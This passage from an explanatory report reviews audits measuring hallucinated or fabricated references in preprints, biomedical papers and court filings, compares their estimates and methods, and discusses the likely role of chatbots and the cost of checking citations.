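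Jones and colleagues also found that participants trusted AI assistants more often than human advisers (83% versus 65%). Li and Aral found slightly lower trust in text that people believed to be AI-written. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because one study involved a live conversation and the other a label on a fixed text.

### Invented references in scientific papers

The experiments mostly tested people with no special knowledge of the subject. Scientists should do better, because they know their field's literature and their papers pass through editors and reviewers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to see how many invented ones got through.

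The researchers searched for each title in two large scholarly databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. They used a language model to remove items that weren't academic works and to repair garbled titles, then looked for the remaining ones on Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured the share that failed before chatbots became common and attributed any later increase to hallucination.

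The papers came from four collections. Three hold mainly preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical papers.

| Collection | Estimated hallucinated references, August 2025 | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
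| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

For 2025 as a whole, the estimate is 146,932. This assumes that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

Most of the affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones, so a reviewer who looks up two or three of a paper's references will probably find that they exist. If 2 of a paper's 40 references are invented, a reviewer who checks three at random has about an 85% chance of missing both.

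Peer review caught few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The true figure may be somewhat lower if some of these references were real works missing from the databases, because reviewers had no reason to remove those. The highest-impact journals had markedly fewer hallucinated references and the lowest-impact journals had markedly more, but there was no clear trend in between.

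Papers with invented references often came from inexperienced researchers. On arXiv, the last-named authors on these papers, who are usually the most senior, had published 62% fewer earlier papers than those on comparable papers without invented references. Papers by one author or a small team were also affected more often. The person who accepts an invented reference therefore often knows less of the literature and has fewer colleagues to catch the mistake.

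### A second audit of medical papers

Another audit, published in *The Lancet* by a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, covered papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
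|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The fabricated references were convincing because they suited the paper's subject, followed the correct format, named real researchers and had plausible dates. In one 2025 paper on a surgical technique for diverting urine, 60% of the 30 references that the team could check were fabricated. All of the fabricated ones were about that narrow subject and listed real urologists as authors.

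Zhao and colleagues found a partly similar pattern on arXiv. The names in hallucinated references were less likely than usual to match any known researcher, but those that did match belonged to researchers who had published 69% more papers than researchers named in comparable real references. A well-known name makes a reference look more credible, but it also makes an expert more likely to notice that the person never wrote the paper.

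### Why the totals differ

An estimate of 146,932 references in one year seems hard to reconcile with 4,046 in just over three years. Their different scope explains part of the gap, but not most of it. The larger figure includes three preprint collections, yet PubMed Central alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the monthly total in the first audit.

The two estimates for PubMed Central still differ by a factor of about 20. At the end of 2025, the Columbia team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. It checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of the references were fabricated. The first audit's estimate for August 2025 was 0.27%.

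The most likely reason is that the Columbia team could check only the 97.1 million references, out of 126 million, that had an identifier. It compared each of these with the record for its identifier and searched for the title if the two didn't match. Invented references often have no identifier. Seifi and Seyfi found that 54% of those in their test had none, so many could be among the 29 million that the Columbia team didn't check.

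The standard of proof also differs. The Columbia team counted a reference as invented only after failing to find it in four databases, and its system was right about 91% of the time when it flagged one. Zhao and colleagues estimated how many more unmatched references there were than usual, without classifying individual references. If authors have started citing more real works that the databases don't cover, those works would add to the estimate.

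The Columbia figure is therefore close to a minimum for the papers it covers. Zhao and colleagues also consider their own figure conservative, because their method ignores wrong authors and dates and accepts a title that several other papers have cited. Their figure depends more than the Columbia figure on the assumption that nothing else about references changed after 2022.

### Whether AI is the cause

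Both audits found a steep rise from 2024 onwards. This timing fits the spread of chatbots, since a paper written with one in 2023 might take several months to appear in print. But neither team knows how any particular reference came about.

The Columbia team mentions other possible causes, including changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes and the growth of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. In one surgical journal, 11 papers from 2025, on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria, shared the same two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. Paper mills can also use chatbots, so the two explanations overlap.

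Zhao and colleagues have more direct evidence. They used the word choice in each arXiv abstract to estimate how much of it was AI writing. Fields with more AI-style writing had more hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44, and so did individual papers with more AI-style writing. This doesn't prove that chatbots wrote the references, because careless authors might both use AI and neglect their references. But AI is the most plausible main cause, given the correlation, the timing, and laboratory tests in which chatbots routinely invent references.

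Invalid references appeared in papers before chatbots. Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight publication venues in AI and computer security. An average of 0.89% of papers contained at least one invalid reference from 2020 to 2024, rising to 1.61% in 2025. If the earlier average is a fair baseline, more than half of the affected papers in 2025 might have had an invalid reference anyway.

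### The cost of checking

The same audit gives an idea of how much work it takes to check references. The software flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references, and 16 people spent about a month examining them by hand. That is about 158 references each, or seven or eight per working day if they did nothing else. They found 739 invalid references across 604 papers, so more than two thirds of the flagged references were false alarms.

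These were the hardest cases, and most references take far less time. Even so, a reviewer with 30 to 50 references to check, no pay and a deadline will usually assume that they exist. Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers and received 94 valid responses:

- 87.2% used AI tools in their work.
- 41.5% of authors said they copied BibTeX entries without checking them.
- 76.7% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly.
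- 74.5% of all respondents thought peer review was ineffective at catching citation errors.

The sample is small, and people who care about the problem may have been more likely to respond. Researchers may also be reluctant to admit carelessness, so the real figures could be higher.

Searching for a title is also becoming a less reliable test. Once a published paper cites an invented work, Google Scholar may create an entry for that work. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have increased steeply since 2024. A careful author who searches for the title may find it, with other papers apparently citing it, and conclude that the work is real. The entry would not link to the work itself, but the same is true of entries for many old or obscure publications.

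### Court filings

Lawyers have a stronger incentive than most academics to check citations, because a judge can penalise them for citing a case that doesn't exist, but they still make the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* report in which Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, said that AI hallucinations had created errors in one of its court filings. A firm that size can afford to have someone check every citation, so a lack of resources is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

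Zhao and colleagues expect hallucinations to be more common and harder to detect in legal filings than in science, which has better indexes and several rounds of review. This may be too pessimistic about invented cases, because a lawyer can look up a court decision by name and the opposing side benefits from exposing a false one. A peer reviewer, by contrast, gains almost nothing by finding an invented reference. The prediction is more convincing for filings that cite a real case but misstate what the court decided, because someone has to read the decision to notice the error.
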